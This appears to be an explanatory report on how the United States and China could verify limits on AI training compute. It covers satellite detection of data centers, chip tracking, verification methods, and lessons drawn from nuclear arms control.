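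Analysts can roughly estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. The research group Epoch AI estimated 200 to 500 MW for xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, and the published figure was 300 MW. Pictures can also show whether a building is in use. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* treats colored blurs on one building's cooling fans as evidence that the building is running, since the blurs appear when the fans turn.

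Thermal images can show that a data center is busy, but not what it is being used for, because chips give off heat whether they are mining bitcoin, training a model or answering customers' questions. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, published one of a busy data center in Texas that belongs to a bitcoin miner. American officials had a similar problem in 1969, when they considered a ban on testing missiles that release several warheads. Their spy satellites released several film capsules, and the office that ran the satellites could find no visible difference between releasing capsules and releasing warheads that was precise enough to write into a ban.

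The supply chain for AI chips is narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese entities hold 1.12 million of the rest. China is also developing its own supply chain, which will be harder for foreigners to track.

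Job advertisements and research papers give hints about what a company is working on. Chinese companies publish many of their models, so anyone can test them, but a developer's best model may be unpublished. Even in the United States, outsiders often don't know who uses a given data center. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* suggests that Google DeepMind uses that site, but labels this as speculative. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant share of AI computing power.

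### How small a data center can satellites find?

In a taxonomy published in July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide the enforcement of a limit on AI into three tasks: finding hidden chips, tracking new ones, and making sure nobody misuses the chips under supervision. They expect the first to fail soonest, because a dangerous project will need fewer chips as AI becomes more efficient, and small sites are harder to find.

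They measure a site's size in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW. They conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above that size if nobody is trying to hide them. The best clue is the cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite sees |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a building that seems too small for them |
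| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

A building that houses 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A small building with a row of cooling towers therefore stands out.

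The 10 MW figure comes from a 2025 analysis by Joshua Clymer. His image classifier found every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). He had no examples between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the method's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one study, and that more effort or secret intelligence methods might find smaller sites.

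Deliberate concealment is a bigger uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be hard to hide. They estimate that on the order of a million chips may remain unaccounted for after further tracing, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000. Their analysis does not cover consumer graphics chips, legal obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

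### What 10,000 chips could train

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer uses 40 percent of that capacity for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, 10,000 chips will perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

A hidden site could train a model with six to eight times as much computation as DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, both released in 2025. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120b. But the largest developers have far more computing power. Google's Omaha data center has the equivalent of about 199,000 H100s and, on the same assumptions, could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or 20 times as many as the hidden site.

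Whether satellites are good enough depends on the limit on training compute that states want to check. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten survey set the limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. The next table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
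|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Satellites would be quite useful for checking a training compute limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because a violator would need either a very large site or a long time to exceed it. They would be almost useless for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a site that looked like a supermarket from above could exceed in a month. Better algorithms also weaken any red line on training compute, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

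A cheater could also spread a training run over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that such an operation would very probably be detected, but it assumes an international agreement is already in force.

Some of the most important developments can't be detected from outside the building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring known chips can't rule out progress on algorithms in small secret data centers. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that models can gain new abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question, without another training run. Satellite images also can't show whether chips are serving customers or running AI agents that do research. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's progress had doubled in speed, and the US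 government might not detect the same change at a Chinese laboratory.

### Can monitoring keep up?

Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that these gaps make threats of sabotage dangerous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for dominance, and attack. It might also miss a powerful new model design and fail to act.

Arnold's main objection is that chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. R1 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. On the assumptions above, about 1,300 H100s could have done R1's estimated training in 90 days, at a site far too small for satellites to pick out. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to understand it in time. Monitoring would also have to cover at least a dozen American laboratories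 working on advanced models, some at several sites. Spying more closely on a rival can itself raise tensions, and a government that fears sabotage has good reason to spread false reports that it is behind.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states need better ways to tell destabilizing projects from harmless ones. They expect AI-assisted verification to help once development becomes less centralized. Arnold answers that these tools don't exist yet and may come too late. In reply to similar criticism, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that superintelligence would probably take months or years to arrive after AI began recursively improving itself, and that states can start with the intelligence-gathering they already have.

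The R1 example is less damaging than it looks, because DeepSeek published the model, which let rivals examine it immediately, and because R1 only roughly caught up with American models. The worry about speed is more serious. According to an American document released by the National Reconnaissance Office, Washington accepted the arms limits of the 1970s partly because it assumed that Moscow could not hide a breakout long enough to gain real dominance. That assumption made imperfect monitoring tolerable, but it would no longer hold if AI could produce an overwhelming lead in weeks.

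How accurate a government's information must be depends partly on what the government will do with it. A false alarm that leads to an attack could start a war. If the United States were only deciding whether to extend a three-month pause, a false alarm would lead to an awkward diplomatic exchange with China. Monitoring that is too inaccurate to justify sabotage may therefore still be good enough to support reciprocal restraint.

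### What states could prepare now

Governments can develop methods for verifying limits on AI before they agree to any. Some of these methods already exist, but the United States and China do not use them with each other.

| Method | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | In use, when companies invite them |
| Shared test methods | Proposed for the United States and China |
| Remote video inspection of data centers | Fairly well established |
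| Checking a chip's location by signal delay | New, but possible with existing technology |
| Monitoring a cluster's network traffic | Research proposal |
| Chips that report how they were used | Under development, and not yet secure enough |
| On-site inspections | Possible now, but only a proposal between the two countries |

The location check uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as not invasive. It also describes a cruder one, in which an inspector tells a buyer at short notice to send back randomly chosen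 chips. The paper suggests that the United States could test such methods while enforcing its export controls and later use them to verify compliance with an international agreement. However, China may be slow to trust methods that the United States first used to deny it chips.

Knowing where a chip is does not show what it is used for. A chip could keep a tamper-resistant record of its work, but Scher and colleagues think current technology probably has flaws that would let owners evade this check. They would keep inspectors on site until the technology improves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the data that flows in and out of a cluster, so that neither country has to trust the other's processors. A simpler option is to connect chips with cables that are fast enough to run a finished model but too slow to train one,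 since training needs much faster connections with the algorithms of 2025. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any data.

If neither government trusts other verification methods, *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests switching off the AI chips as a last resort and letting the rival's inspectors confirm it. This is easy to check and reveals no secrets, but the chips earn no money while they are off.

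*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, although it takes many people and can't be continuous. The strictest audits, which would include taking sample chips apart and watching constantly for deception, are not yet feasible. Inspectors could start by practicing in their own countries. An American team could try to hide a training run in an American data center while another team looked for it, and Chinese teams could do the same in China. The two governments could then compare results without opening a site to each other.

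Nuclear testing provides two precedents for countries preparing verification together. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and trying out seismic methods that later became part of the 1996 test-ban treaty. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured an underground explosion at the other country's test site. The measurements helped the two governments agree on how to verify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of tests, which both ratified in 1990. AI scientists would have to work much faster, and Daley recommends short rounds of testing that might begin unofficially or in each country separately.

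Scher and colleagues list other steps that governments could take without a treaty, such as sharing the locations of large data centers and giving notice of major training runs. Sharing locations would reveal little to rivals, who can find most large sites anyway. It would also make an undeclared site more suspicious.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends combining several imperfect methods so that each covers the others' weaknesses. If three methods each miss half of all hidden sites, and their misses are independent, only one site in eight will escape all three. But the methods may well miss the same sites. An underground data center with its own generators would escape both satellites and electricity records, so a third method, such as interviews with former employees, would help more than a better satellite.

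### When openness helps an attacker

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreeing on how many times a year each could inspect the other under a ban on all nuclear tests. Khrushchev offered three inspections and Washington wanted seven. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, uses the episode to show that neither number came from a scientist. Seismometers couldn't always tell a small test from an earthquake, but inspectors could be spies, so each government was weighing its doubts about the other's compliance against its own exposure to spying. They failed to agree, and that year's treaty didn't ban underground tests.

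The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley summarizes, think this problem explains why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough transparency to be confident that its rival is complying, but the same transparency may reveal the rival's weak points, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would prefer restraint to a race.

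Suppose, as in the earlier games, that mutual restraint is worth 2 more to each state than a race. Washington will hold back only if it has at least a 70 percent chance of detecting a secret Chinese training run. Satellites alone give it a 40 percent chance, and records of how China uses its chips would raise this to 80 percent. But the records would also reveal where Chinese computing is most vulnerable, a loss of 3 for Beijing. That is more than Beijing would gain from restraint, so it refuses to open them. If the two sides could design records that revealed much less about these vulnerabilities and reduced Beijing's loss to 1, both would be better off with a deal.

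Some weapons are easier to monitor than others. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use, so states can count silos by satellite without entering them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks it may learn valuable commercial secrets. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program inside apparently civilian laboratories. AI falls in between, because a data center is as visible as a silo, but one computing cluster may serve a company's customers, its researchers and an intelligence agency.

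Verification works best with a measurement that reveals only whether a state has complied. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI system is dangerous.

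Under what Daley calls filterability, the inspected state should be able to check exactly what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have reduced information leaks in six narrow tasks, but Daley says nobody knows whether the approach would withstand a determined government. AI makes the problem worse, because a rival could combine routine records of chip use with satellite pictures and job advertisements to work out a laboratory's schedule. The rival could also store the records and analyze them again in five years with a better model.

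Daley fears that a government worried about spying will limit the records it hands over, leaving doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians in the other country could then use that doubt to demand more access, which would make the first government more worried. He recommends agreeing in advance on how to test claims about evasion, so that opponents of a deal can't keep inventing new ones. How much doubt to accept would still be a political choice, as it was in 1963.

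The trade-off is weaker for some kinds of transparency than for others. A list of large data centers would give China few targets it didn't already have. Details of how a cluster's chips connect, or how often it breaks down, would be far more useful to a saboteur. Governments could therefore start by sharing what satellites already reveal, and wait to share details from inside the buildings until they have better ways to filter out sensitive information.

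### Warning without a cap

Daley proposes that the United States and China each declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it in a limited way. Neither would have to cancel or shrink a run. A joint technical office would compare records of chip use with each country's stock of chips, and could ask for access if it found a discrepancy.

States have agreed before to give notice of an activity without limiting it. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to tell each other at least 24 hours before they test-launch a long-range ballistic missile, but it doesn't restrict the number of launches. Early-warning satellites detect each launch within minutes, so an unannounced one would be obvious. No sensor would reveal an unannounced AI training run as quickly.

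Reciprocal warning eases Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. If a state has given up nothing in return for notice and hasn't relaxed its own precautions, it is no worse off when its rival hides a training run. It can therefore accept a lower chance of detecting hidden runs and ask for less access. But notice is worth less than restraint, so states will not reveal much to get it.

The country in the lead has the least to gain from early notice of a rival's breakthrough. Suppose a government would lose 4 units to hurried countermeasures if the breakthrough were a surprise, but only 1 with early notice. A government that sees a 30 percent chance of such a surprise gains 0.9 from notice, and will join if it loses 0.5 by sharing the required records. A leader that sees only a 10 percent chance gains 0.3, so it will stay out. Daley accepts that his proposal works only if neither side expects a small lead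 to become permanent. The United States might still join if it thought notice would keep Beijing from mistaking a routine run for a bid for dominance.

The warning also has to come early. With 100,000 chips, a developer could perform 3 × 10²⁵ operations in nine days, so a joint office that took two weeks to notice an undeclared run would find the model finished and possibly already copied. Daley would want monitoring during the run and penalties agreed in advance.

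That design would need a formal agreement and new laws in both countries. A simpler version could start in the AI dialogue, with each government telling the other the month, place and rough size of the largest run its companies planned. Satellites could then confirm that the site existed and was operating, but not that the run was as small as declared. Companies would object to giving competitors a clue about their next release. A saboteur could also use the notice to plan an attack, so each government would probably want the other to promise not to attack declared sites.
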